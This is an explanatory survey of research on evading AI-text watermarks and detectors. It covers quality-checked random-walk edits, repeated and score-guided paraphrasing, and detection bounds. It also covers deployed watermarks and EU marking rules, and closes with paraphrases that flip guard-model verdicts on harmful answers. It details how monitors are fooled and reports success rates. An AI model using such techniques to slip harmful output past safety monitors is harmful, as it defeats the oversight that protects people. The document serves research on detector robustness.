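Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the first 20 tokens of a news article and had it write about 200 more with a watermark. They tested three watermarking schemes. KGW uses the key and the preceding tokens to pick a set of "green" tokens at each position, and makes the model more likely to choose them. Unigram is a variant of KGW that provably survives a limited number of edits. EXP leaves the model's distribution of texts unchanged when averaged over keys.

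At each step, the walk removed a few neighbouring words, and T5-XL, a weaker language model, filled the gap. A reward model then compared the new draft with the watermarked original twice, once in each order, and the walk discarded any draft that lost both times. A second check looked for grammar mistakes and text that didn't make sense.

The table gives average z-scores, where a z-score is the number of standard deviations a text scores above the average for unwatermarked text. A detector that flags every text above 1.645 has a false positive rate of 5%.

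| Watermark | z-score before | z-score after | GPT-4's rating of the edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.068 |

The rating is +1 when GPT-4 strongly prefers the edited text, −1 when it strongly prefers the original, and 0 otherwise. So for KGW, strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the edited text by about 9 per 100 comparisons. Slight preferences count as ties, so a walk that made every text slightly worse could still score zero.

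These averages cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, so they don't measure how often it failed. Zhang and colleagues also describe stopping a walk as soon as the detector's z-score fell below 1.645, which would explain why the KGW average ended at 1.63. This rule requires an editor who can see the detector's score, which the editor in the theorem cannot. For an editor with no knowledge of the detector, they instead stopped the walk once it had replaced about 70% of the words.

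In a smaller test on 12 texts, the z-score fell steadily as the edits accumulated, while GPT-4's rating stayed around zero. The walk also worked on longer texts. The z-score of unedited texts kept rising with length, as expected when there is more text to count, but the z-score of edited texts levelled off.

The walk would be pointless if T5-XL could write good articles by itself, so as a control, Zhang and colleagues had it write 40 continuations from the same kind of opening. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time, regardless of the order in which it saw the two texts. They concluded that the quality check was crucial to the attack. The control shows that the editing model was far weaker than the watermarked one, but it doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, because T5-XL also lacked a good text to start from. Isolating the judge's contribution would have required running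 the same edits without a judge.

### Tracing edited texts to their origin

Harel-Canada and colleagues worked with longer texts, of about 650 words. Llama-3.1-70B generated 270 of them from prompts for essays, news articles and stories, some open-ended and some very detailed. The team tested KGW and two schemes meant to survive paraphrasing, SIR and Adaptive. SIR chooses its favoured tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text, while Adaptive marks only places where many different words would fit. The edits ranged from single words to whole documents.

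To look for signs of slow mixing, the team took two original answers to the same prompt, edited one, and asked a language model which of the two the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would do no better than chance.

The models could almost always tell which of two originals an edited text came from. Each of the 4,555 lineage tests covered about ten texts sampled along one walk, and a model failed a test if it couldn't consistently place every text. Llama-3.1-70B passed 98.8% of the tests. GPT-4o resolved 49 of Llama's 53 failures, and o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, resolved the other four. A harder version used 500 sentence edits and the most detailed prompts, which make the two originals more alike. Llama failed 13 of those 54 tests and GPT-4o failed 3 of the 13, but o3-mini-high again traced every text.

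This is weak evidence of slow mixing for single-word edits. The walks took 1,000 steps, each changing 1.8 words on average, and the judge accepted about 80% of proposals. Even if those changes had been made at random, about a tenth of the words would have stayed the same, which is enough for a tracer to use. The sentence edits are a better test, because 150 of them are enough to reword every sentence several times. After 108 such edits, one essay on space exploration was almost entirely reworded, but like the original, it still discussed NASA's plan to reach the Moon by 2024 and the prospect of finding helium-3 there.

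That essay suggests another interpretation of the result. A model that paraphrases one sentence at a time tends to keep each sentence's point, so the walk may never leave the set of essays that make the same points in the same order. It could mix quickly within that set and still be fully traceable. The lineage test can't distinguish a walk that mixes slowly from one confined to such a set, though either would violate the theorem's assumptions.

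Of the 53 tests that Llama failed, 40 involved educational essays, although these made up a third of all the tests. Two essays on the importance of space exploration make many of the same points, whereas two stories usually have different characters. The essay failures probably reflect how similar the original essays were to each other more than how much the walk had changed the text.

### How well judges notice small losses

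The theorem assumes the editor has a perfect judge of quality. To find out how far real judges fall short, Harel-Canada and colleagues edited answers to 100 varied prompts up to 20 times. Several of the coauthors then compared the edited texts with the originals without knowing which was which. In 795 comparisons, they preferred the original 441 times and the edited text 13 times, and called the other 341 a tie. Even short chains of edits therefore visibly lowered quality more than half the time.

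The team then asked language models and reward models to predict whether the raters had seen a loss of quality. They scored each judge out of 100 by F1, which combines how often its verdicts are right with how many of the relevant cases it finds. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 556 of the ratings, scored 77.4 on the other 239. InternLM, the reward model that guided the main experiments, scored 69.8, and the raters considered about a third of the texts it approved to be worse. A judge that always answered "worse" would have been right 56% of the time.

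A model's reputation did not reliably predict its score. One reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether such models prefer better answers, but only 26.4 here. Telling a good answer from a bad one is a different task from noticing that the fifteenth small edit has introduced a contradiction. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that language models learn mostly from finished writing and seldom see drafts with corrections. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

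It is less clear how much these errors matter over a long walk. Harel-Canada and colleagues calculate that if 70.9% of a judge's approvals are correct, it has a 96% chance of approving at least one damaged draft within ten steps. But this assumes independent errors and counts damage in any draft, while the editor cares about the last one. The judges compared each draft with the original, so a later check could catch damage that an earlier one missed. After 150 sentence edits steered by InternLM, human raters found quality intact in 48% of texts. If each step had carried an independent 29% risk of lasting damage, almost none of the texts would have remained intact.

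A second judge, a Llama model trained on the ratings, scored 76.9 on the 20-edit benchmark, higher than InternLM. In the 150-step walks it did worse than InternLM, and only 40% of texts kept their quality. The difference may be due to chance, but the team reasonably attributes it to the list of all changes that this judge was given, which became unwieldy as the walk went on. A benchmark of short chains may not identify the best judge for long ones.

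All these judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models are now available, so newer judges could score higher than 77.4. Cost also matters, since the team considered even the trained GPT-4o too expensive to steer a long walk.

A better judge would reject damaging edits that a weak judge accepts, including some that remove the watermark. The texts that escaped detection would be better, but there might be fewer of them within a fixed number of steps.

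### How often the walks removed a watermark

In the main experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran each walk for a fixed number of steps and then checked the detector's score. They counted a walk as successful if the final score was no more than two standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 2.3%. For each combination of watermark and edit, ten volunteers then compared up to 20 of the unflagged texts with their originals. The team multiplied the removal rate by the share of those texts that the volunteers found at least as good as the originals.

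Each cell below gives the removal rate before and after this correction.

| Edit | Steps | Adaptive | Labelled KGW | Labelled SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1,000 | 0% / 0% | 20.0% / 4.0% | 57.9% / 2.9% |
| Word with many alternatives | 1,000 | 0% / 0% | 0.6% / 0% | 27.5% / 0% |
| Short span | 250 | 1.5% / 1.5% | 32.4% / 22.7% | 37.4% / 9.4% |
| Sentence | 150 | 19.2% / 7.7% | 56.5% / 19.8% | 74.7% / 48.6% |
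| Paraphrase of the whole document | 100 | 45.2% / 18.1% | 44.4% / 17.8% | 46.1% / 13.8% |
| Whole document written afresh | 100 | 1.2% / 1.2% | 8.5% / 4.3% | 14.0% / 12.9% |
| Sentence, then adjustments elsewhere | 100 | 4.7% / 2.9% | 7.8% / 3.1% | 49.1% / 29.4% |

The average over all 21 combinations is 26.1% before review and 10.5% after it. Three of the seven kinds of edit rework the whole document and are hardly local, but excluding them changes the averages only slightly, to 27.3% and 9.7%.

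The last two column labels are probably swapped. The walks labelled SIR started from an average score of 5.32, but the paper's dataset description gives that figure for KGW. KGW texts also started near 6 in the earlier study. The best result in the table, 74.7% for sentence edits, therefore probably belongs to KGW, the simplest of the three schemes.

A sensible editor would avoid methods that hardly ever work, and so would succeed more often than the average over all the combinations. Sentence edits succeeded far more often than word edits once the volunteers' judgments were counted. Replacing random words removed the watermark in 57.9% of one set of walks, but only 1 of the 20 texts reviewed was as good as its original. The judge had approved about four in five of the word edits, so the drop in quality was largely due to its errors.

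The choice of watermark mattered as much as the edit. Averaged over all seven kinds of edit, the removal rate before review was about 10% for Adaptive, 24% for KGW and 44% for SIR. Adaptive was the hardest to remove, but it sometimes garbled the text it marked. One of its outputs had more than 250 grammatical errors, mostly stray capital letters.

In the published version, Harel-Canada and colleagues report the volunteers' optional comments, which describe mistakes in some of the texts. A barista became a waitress, a character changed name halfway through a story, and a climate summit took place in 2113. Local edits can easily cause such mistakes. But only 19 of the 289 reviews included a comment, and some were critical of both texts.

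The human evidence has other weaknesses. Most of the volunteers had backgrounds in science and engineering, with no special training in judging prose. Any preference for the original, however slight, counted as a loss of quality, even though a reader choosing between two equally good texts will sometimes pick the original. The best corrected removal rate, 48.6%, depends on 13 favourable verdicts out of 20. With a sample that small, the true share of good texts could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 61%.

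### Why the two studies disagree

Harel-Canada and colleagues counted every walk, while Zhang and colleagues left failed walks out of their averages. The same attack could therefore have both a 26% removal rate and an average z-score of 1.6 among its successes.

The editors also had different information about the detector's score. An editor that can see the score can stop when it is low enough, keeping a success that a longer walk might lose because the score fluctuates. Harel-Canada and colleagues recorded both the lowest and the last score of each walk. Using the lowest score instead of the last raises average removal from 26.1% to 36.4%. For sentence edits, removal reaches 88% and 89% on two of the watermarks but only 35% on Adaptive. The volunteers reviewed only final texts, so nobody knows how many of these extra successes read well.

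The earlier walks also edited each text more thoroughly. They ran for up to 200 steps on about 150 words, replacing six words at a time, which is enough to replace each word about eight times. The later span walks had 250 steps for about 650 words and changed 8.7 words per step, which would replace each word only about three times even if no edits were rejected.

The two studies' findings on quality are the hardest to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues removed repetitive watermarked texts before they started, and their GPT-4 rating ignored slight preferences. Harel-Canada and colleagues kept the flawed texts, which should have made it easier for an edited version to equal its original, but their ten volunteers still preferred the original in about 60% of cases. That is a small sample, but the volunteers' judgments are better evidence about small losses in quality than GPT-4's strong preferences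 are.

The studies are most comparable on the span edit against what is probably KGW. In the later study, this edit removed the watermark in 37.4% of walks, or 60.7% when the detector's score was used to decide when to stop. Of the 20 final texts reviewed, 5 were as good as their originals. Together, the experiments show that a walk can often remove a simple watermark, especially from a short text, but that the judges of the time often missed the damage the edits caused.

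Both teams also set the editor a harder target than it would face with many real detectors. A 5% or 2.3% false positive rate is far too high for a university that checks thousands of essays, and Zhang and colleagues note that such uses need a very low rate. A lower rate requires a higher threshold, which is easier to get under. In the later study, the KGW texts started with a score of 5.32 and had to fall to 1.27 to count as unwatermarked. If the scores of ordinary texts follow a normal distribution, a detector that flags one ordinary text in a million would have a threshold of about 4.2, so the score would have to fall only a little more than a quarter as far.

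### Traceable texts that pass

The lineage test and the removal rates come from the same kinds of walk, and together they show that a text can pass the detector long before its walk has mixed. Sentence edits left every text traceable to its origin, but in the best case about three quarters of the final texts passed.

Slow mixing weakens the theorem's guarantee, but it doesn't protect the monitor, because a walk can leave the flagged region well before it mixes, as it did in the toy example. Someone tracing a real text back to its original can use anything that survives the edits, such as the order of the arguments or a character's name. A watermark detector that counts favoured words measures only the wording, which changes much sooner.

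It protects a monitor only if the monitor reads features that change slowly. The low removal rates for Adaptive fit this idea, since the words that scheme favours depend on meaning. They don't establish it, because Adaptive's texts also differed in quality and watermark strength.

### Walks on images

Zhang and colleagues also tried their walk on images. At each step, an image model repainted a small random square, and a reward model judged the result. After 100 accepted steps, the average p-value rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059 for a watermark called Stable Signature, and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for an older watermark. GPT-4 strongly preferred the original somewhat more often than the edited image, with average ratings of −0.088 and −0.138. The researchers call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the models that made the images.

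Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, compared attacks on three watermarks that a provider adds after an image is finished. Two, Videoseal and TrustMark, use neural networks. The third, Broken-Arrows, dates from 2008 and hides its signal in a secret set of directions. The researchers found the original image walk slow and inefficient, and said that repainting often distorted what the picture showed. They built a simpler version that repeatedly passes the picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it.

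The attack measured quality with PSNR, which depends only on the average squared difference between pixels. It used PSNR to decide when to stop, not whether to keep each edit, so it was not a quality-checked walk in the theorem's sense. PSNR also measures closeness to the watermarked image rather than how well an image answers a prompt.

Gesny and Giboulot report that their version removed watermarks far more effectively with a fraction of the computation. It did considerable damage to the Broken-Arrows watermark, on which a rival attack guided by a preference model had no effect. The damage comes from filtering and has little to do with mixing, since shrinking the image and passing it through the autoencoder removes the medium-scale detail that carries much of the watermark's signal.

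In attacks that used such a stand-in for the detector, the ranking of the watermarks depended on how much distortion the editor would accept. Broken-Arrows held up best when changes were limited to 35 decibels or better, a typical pixel error of less than about 2% of the full range. Videoseal did better when larger changes were allowed. The detectors in these tests had a false positive rate of one in a million, so an image could pass with a trace of its watermark that a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would have caught.

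## Paraphrase tests of AI-text detectors, in the laboratory and in use

The standard test of an AI-text detector's robustness is paraphrasing, a cruder method than a quality-checked walk. A second language model rewrites the whole text, and the researchers run the detector again. Some studies paraphrase the text once. Others paraphrase it several times in a row, or produce many versions and keep the one with the lowest detector score, which requires access to the detector. Researchers usually measure quality at the end instead of rejecting bad versions along the way. The results show how well detectors work on reworded text, but are only indirect evidence about long chains of small, checked edits.

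### A single rewrite

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphraser called DIPPER. They trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels, which express the same content in different words. Its settings control how many words change and how much of the text is reordered. They paraphrased texts of about 300 tokens once each and set every detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

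At the strongest setting, detection of the KGW watermark fell from 100% to 57.2%. Detection by DetectGPT, which needs no watermark key, fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how much they lower its probability under a language model. Most changes lower the probability of machine-written text because it consists largely of likely words. By an automatic measure, about 94% of the paraphrases were closer in meaning to their originals than the average human paraphrase is. GPTZero and a classifier from OpenAI detected fewer than a quarter of these texts even before paraphrasing. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 for low accuracy.

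Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which a provider stores everything its model writes, and the detector searches this database for an output that resembles the submitted text. The method therefore doesn't depend on subtle patterns in the wording. With one million stored outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 98.3% of the paraphrases when the texts imitated books and 90.0% when they imitated Wikipedia. With 15 million outputs, the figures fell to 97.3% and 80.4%, because a larger database contains more chance resemblances to human writing and the similarity threshold has to rise to keep the false positive rate at 1%. The method needs about 50 tokens to work well, and it caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens.

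This detector flags any text that resembles a stored output. It will usually still flag a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, but a series of small edits, each checked for quality, may gradually turn an essay into a different one of equal quality. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, texts could still be traced to their originals after hundreds of edits, which suggests that this could take a long time. But their tracer only had to choose between two originals, which is far easier than searching millions. The database also raises privacy concerns, and it can't cover models that people download and run themselves.

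### Repeated rewriting and choice by score

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, ran DIPPER on its own output for up to five rounds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the KGW detector caught 99.8% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, 80.7% after one round, fewer than half after two, and fewer than a fifth after five. The retrieval detector caught nearly everything after one round but only about 60% after five, even though its database held just 1,000 outputs.

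Paid raters scored 70% of the DIPPER paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving content, and 89% for grammar. Among texts paraphrased five times, 61% scored that high for content. In a separate check, a model answered 95.5% of questions correctly from passages paraphrased five times, compared with 97% from the originals. So most of the facts survived, but some texts may have escaped retrieval because their content had changed. These rounds resemble a series of repeated edits, but with very large changes and no quality check. An editor with a good way to judge quality could have discarded the worst rounds and tried again.

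Sadasivan and colleagues also let the editor see detector scores. Choosing the lowest-scoring of the five rounds for each text reduced watermark detection to 4.0% on a smaller model's output. The gain was smaller against a trained classifier, where one pass through a weaker paraphraser lowered detection from 100% to about 92% and choosing the best of ten paraphrases lowered it to 80%. If every paraphrase had an independent 8% chance of passing, about 57% of the texts would have passed within ten attempts, but only 20% did. Some texts evidently stay flagged under most of their paraphrases, so the earlier formula for independent drafts would overestimate this editor's success.

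Search guided by a classifier's output predates these studies. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) attacked text classifiers with Metropolis–Hastings sampling. This method changes words in a series of random steps and is more likely to accept a change if the resulting text is fluent and the classifier gets it wrong.

### A limit on detectors that see only the text

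Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can separate AI text from human text. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. A detector's flagged region is one such set, so

share of AI texts caught ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Catching 90% of AI texts with a false positive rate of 1% therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89. The share caught also can't exceed 1, and averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives

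AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, for example, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models learn to imitate human writing more closely. In their experiments, estimated TV fell as model size increased, but they acknowledge that TV is extremely difficult to estimate for real text.

The bound is less discouraging when a detector has more than one text to judge. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes a reply in which Chakraborty and colleagues showed that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples from the same source grows. For example, a detector that flags 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts is nearly useless for judging one essay. Given 100 independent texts from one source, however, it will flag more than half of them about 97% of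 the time if the source is an AI, and about 2% of the time if it is a person. This helps a website investigating a prolific account more than it helps a teacher with one essay.

A detector that uses a secret key or a database also avoids the pessimistic conclusion. Krishna and colleagues point out that retrieval works equally well however human the model's text sounds. The detector only has to recognise a stored list of texts, and human writers almost never produce any of them by chance, so the total variation distance (TV) in the bound is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues make the same point about watermarked text, whose distribution can be far from that of human writing.

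A malicious teacher could make a retrieval-based detector flag a student's own essay by asking the model to paraphrase it, which would put a close copy in the detector's database. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, the detector then flagged the human original every time.

### Altering human text as well

Most robustness tests compare altered AI text with unaltered human text, but people also proofread, reformat and paraphrase their own writing. Shill and Nandi (2026) altered both kinds of text in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. They took 1,440 human texts and 720 AI texts from RAID, a public test collection, and ran nine detectors on eleven altered versions of each. They set each detector's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, and kept it there throughout.

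Seven of the detectors score a text by the probabilities that language models assign to its words. The other two, RADAR and RoBERTa, are classifiers trained on examples. The table gives the results for a single DIPPER paraphrase.

| Detector | AUROC, nothing altered | AUROC, AI text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | AI texts caught, before → after | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
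| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 74% → 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 69% → 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 58% → 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 38% → 26% | 7% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 41% → 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 21% → 6% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 23% → 7% | 0% |
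| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 24% → 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23% → 19% | 7% |

When only the AI text was paraphrased, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at the fixed cutoff. This can happen because AUROC compares every AI text with every human text, while the share of AI texts caught at a strict cutoff depends only on how many score above nearly all human texts.

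Suppose 70 of 100 AI texts score above every human text, and the other 30 each score above a quarter of the human texts. The AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775, and a cutoff just above the highest human score catches 70 AI texts. After paraphrasing, 60 AI texts score above every human text, and the other 40 each score above 80% of the human texts. The AUROC rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, but the same cutoff catches 60. A university that flags essays above a fixed score would therefore catch fewer AI essays, even though the AUROC had improved.

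Shill and Nandi attribute the change to traces that DIPPER leaves in the text, which make the scores of AI texts more alike. DIPPER leaves these traces in human text too. When they compared paraphrased AI text with paraphrased human text, AUROC fell for all nine detectors. The gains had come partly from detecting machine paraphrasing, regardless of whether a human or an AI wrote the original.

After paraphrasing, the detectors flagged between 0% and 20% of human texts, but when Shill and Nandi inserted characters that readers can't see, the log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of the human texts in one collection and all 1,440 in another. Removing these characters before scoring brought the rate in the first collection back to 1%, so the problem is mostly a failure to clean the input.

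Detection depended more on the choice of AI texts than on most alterations. Binoculars had a perfect AUROC on text from ChatGPT but only 0.43 on text from MPT, an older open model, when MPT sampled words in proportion to their probabilities. Both collections date from 2024, so the detection rates may not carry over to current models.

The results also don't show that paraphrasing has stopped working, because DIPPER dates from 2023 and Krishna and colleagues did not train it against detectors. Shill and Nandi cite a newer paraphraser, trained by reinforcement learning to evade several detectors, that reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%.

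### Replacing one word in five

Of the eleven alterations, synonym replacement is the closest to a chain of local edits. It changed about a fifth of the words in a typical text and kept the meaning better than DIPPER by an automatic measure, yet it lowered most detectors' detection rates far more. Binoculars' rate fell from 74% to 30%, and the GPT-Neo version of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 69% to 22%. The probability-based detectors flagged at most 0.3% of human texts altered in the same way.

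A likely reason is that machine-written text contains many highly probable words, and a synonym is usually less probable. Each replacement therefore tends to lower the score, even if the editor knows nothing about the detector. In the toy space, a random edit also lowered the count on average when the text had many marked words. Here, replacing a fifth of the machine's words was enough to get most of the texts that Binoculars had caught below the cutoff.

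The trained classifiers lost less. RADAR fell from 24% to 16% and RoBERTa from 23% to 17%. Shill and Nandi suggest that these detectors respond to style, which synonyms leave largely intact. But both caught so few texts to begin with that they offered little protection.

No judge checked the replacements one at a time, and sentence similarity can miss a word that is slightly wrong in context. A quality check would reject some replacements, and the study doesn't show how many would remain or whether they would be enough to evade the detector.

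### Rewriting by ordinary chat models

In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) asked four small open models to rewrite text without telling them to avoid detection. For each of 1,800 human texts, each model wrote its own text on the same topic, rewrote that text, and rewrote the human text. The table shows how often three detectors flagged these outputs at a false positive rate of 1%. Two older trained detectors flagged less than 3% of each kind of output.

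| Detector | Written by AI | Written by AI, rewritten by the same model | Written by a person, rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

When a model rewrites its own text, the result therefore remains fairly easy to detect. The model replaces its first choice of words with others to which it also assigns high probability, so the text still looks machine-written. This supports the earlier concern that a long walk may end in text the detector flags if a language model proposes every edit.

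The table also shows that traces of the starting text survive a complete rewrite. Binoculars flagged 83.0% of one kind of rewritten text and 15.1% of the other, depending on who wrote the source. If one rewrite had been enough to mix, the source's author would make no difference and the two rates would be equal.

Perrone and Romano caution that the text's source may not be the only cause of this gap, because the models changed human text more than their own. The average edit distance was 0.60 for human text and 0.35 for the models' own text, where 0 means no change. But one might expect heavier rewriting by a model to make human text look more like AI text, and most of the human text still passed.

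The low rates in the last column would count as failures at a university that bans all AI assistance, but not at one that lets students use AI to polish their own work. Binoculars' 15.1% is also close to the 14% of DIPPER-paraphrased human texts that it flagged in Shill and Nandi's study.

In the first column, Binoculars caught 93.5% of direct AI text with a false positive rate of 1%, so TV, the distance used in the bound proved by Sadasivan and colleagues, must have averaged at least 0.925 in this benchmark. The models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but newer than those Sadasivan and colleagues tested, and the predicted convergence with human writing had not yet made their text hard to detect.

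A detector can also report how much of a text an AI has edited instead of giving one verdict. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates for each word whether an AI changed it and by how much. The average score for a text rises when an AI edits the text further, falls when people edit AI text, and hardly moves when people edit human text. If AI edits also raise the score of text that an AI wrote, an editor who uses a language model to propose small changes might raise the score rather than lower it.

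### A recent watermark after one paraphrase

A single rewrite removed much of the signal from a watermark introduced in August 2026. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) designed the watermark to identify text from stolen models. It works in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The researchers trained three secretly chosen experts to favour words from a secret list. To check a text, the owner runs it through the original model, finds the places where those experts are active, and counts the listed words that follow.

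At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95.3% of texts from OLMoE and 91.6% from a DeepSeek model. After one paraphrase by a different 7-billion-parameter model, it caught 34.9% of the OLMoE texts and 57.0% of the DeepSeek texts. Paraphrasing changes both the words and their routes through the experts, which removes some of the signal and makes the detector check for the rest in the wrong places. By an automatic measure, the paraphrases were much closer in meaning to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt would be.

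te Lintelo and colleagues paraphrased unwatermarked text as well, and the detector flagged at most 1.1% of it. The drop in detection was therefore not accompanied by the kind of false accusations that Shill and Nandi found. They suggest combining the evidence from several texts with the same source, which would help an owner who suspects a whole website but not one who has a single page.

### Watermarks in use

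By August 2024, OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not released it. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI described the watermark as highly accurate and effective against local tampering, including paraphrasing. It was less robust to changes across the whole text, such as translation or rewording by another model, which OpenAI said made it "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". OpenAI was also concerned that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the project had been ready for release for about a year.

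OpenAI gave no detection rates and did not say how much editing counts as local. Its account therefore leaves open whether detection would survive a long chain of small edits, each local by itself, that eventually changes most of the text. In 2026 the company still focused its marking mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

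Google's SynthID system covers text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind released as open source.

According to Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, Claude's watermark uses the four preceding words when choosing each word, so replacing one word can disturb the signal in five places. If an editor replaces a random 20% of the words, only about 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the positions keep their own word and the four before it. A text that scored nine standard deviations above ordinary writing would then score about three. A detector would still flag it at a false positive rate of 1%, but not at one in a million. This calculation treats words as tokens and assumes that the new words match the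 key only by chance.

Anthropic warns that its detector may miss text that is short or mixed with other writing, Axios reports. It also warns that a person's own text may carry the mark even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. A teacher who treats the mark as proof that Claude wrote an essay could therefore accuse a student who used Claude only to correct the grammar.

### The European marking rules

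Anthropic added its watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, whose transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission published a code of practice for these duties in June. The code is voluntary, according to the press release reprinted as CEPIC's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Anthropic has signed it, and Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August must support marking from the start.

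According to the law firm Freshfields, marking must be robust, effective, interoperable and reliable. Providers usually need at least two layers of machine-readable marking, but one is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Another law firm, PLMJ, describes the code's watermark as imperceptible and difficult to remove. It adds that logging is better suited to text than to images or sound, but isn't sufficient alone.

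A provider can therefore comply by watermarking its outputs without keeping a log of them. But Krishna and colleagues' retrieval detector, which survived a single paraphrase far better than the watermark they tested, needs such a log. Privacy is a good reason not to require one. How strict the "difficult to remove" requirement is depends on whose edits regulators have in mind. A watermark can survive a few corrected words, but the theorem on fast-mixing walks suggests that no watermark for ordinary prose could comply if it had to survive every edit that preserves quality.

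### Evidence from real users

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) report in *LLM Detection as an Intervention* that schools, academic conferences and grant agencies use detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram. In their mathematical model, a writer decides how much of the work to give to an AI and how far to edit out the feature the detector looks for. They prove that a detector can lead some writers to use AI more. This can happen when the feature is an annoying habit of the AI, because a writer who has to remove it to avoid detection no longer has that reason to limit AI use.

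Their study also includes data showing that words readers associate with AI, such as "delve", became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release and then declined. Authors may have removed these words one at a time, which would be a simple kind of local editing. But the decline would look the same if they had changed their prompts or if newer models used the words less often.

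Tests of commercial detectors come closer to measuring evasion in practice. Perrone and Romano cite a study in which a small paraphraser, trained to avoid detection, got past commercial detectors, and another in which many detectors performed poorly on text from humanizers. These tests, like the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used, score finished texts. The companies' statements distinguish only light from heavy rewriting. None of this evidence comes from making a series of small edits to an output and checking its quality after each one, so it can't show how often such a series gets past a detector in use.

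## Rewriting tests of monitors that judge content

An essay can lose its watermark without getting worse, but a good answer to a harmful request has to be harmful. An ideal content monitor would therefore flag every good answer to such a request, giving a flagged share of 1, and no quality-checked walk could get past it.

Real monitors score features that tend to accompany harm, such as hostile vocabulary or a plainly stated criminal aim, because they can't measure harm directly. An answer can lose those features and still be harmful. A series of small edits that keeps the answer harmful can get past the monitor only by reaching a version that the monitor wrongly passes. How easily that happens depends on how closely the scored features correspond to harm.

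This doesn't apply when the task doesn't require the flagged property. If a monitor flags a restaurant review for an ethnic slur, an editor can delete the slur without making the review less useful. The new version passes because it is no longer harmful, which is what the monitor's designers wanted.

To keep a harmful answer useful, the editor needs a quality judge to check whether each draft still carries out the request. A provider that recognises the request as harmful could run the same judge as its monitor, and would then flag every draft the editor wants to keep. So the editor needs a better judge than the provider has, or one that is too slow or expensive for the provider to run on every output.

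### Paraphrases that change a guard model's verdict

Pinneri and Louizos tested a larger and a smaller version of each of three open guard models on answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for hate-speech detection. A language model paraphrased each answer several times and discarded any paraphrase it judged to differ in meaning. The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one remaining paraphrase gets the opposite verdict from the original. The table groups answers by their original score, where 0 is unsafe and 1 is safe.

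| Guard model | Flip rate, confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Flip rate, ambiguous | Flip rate, confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
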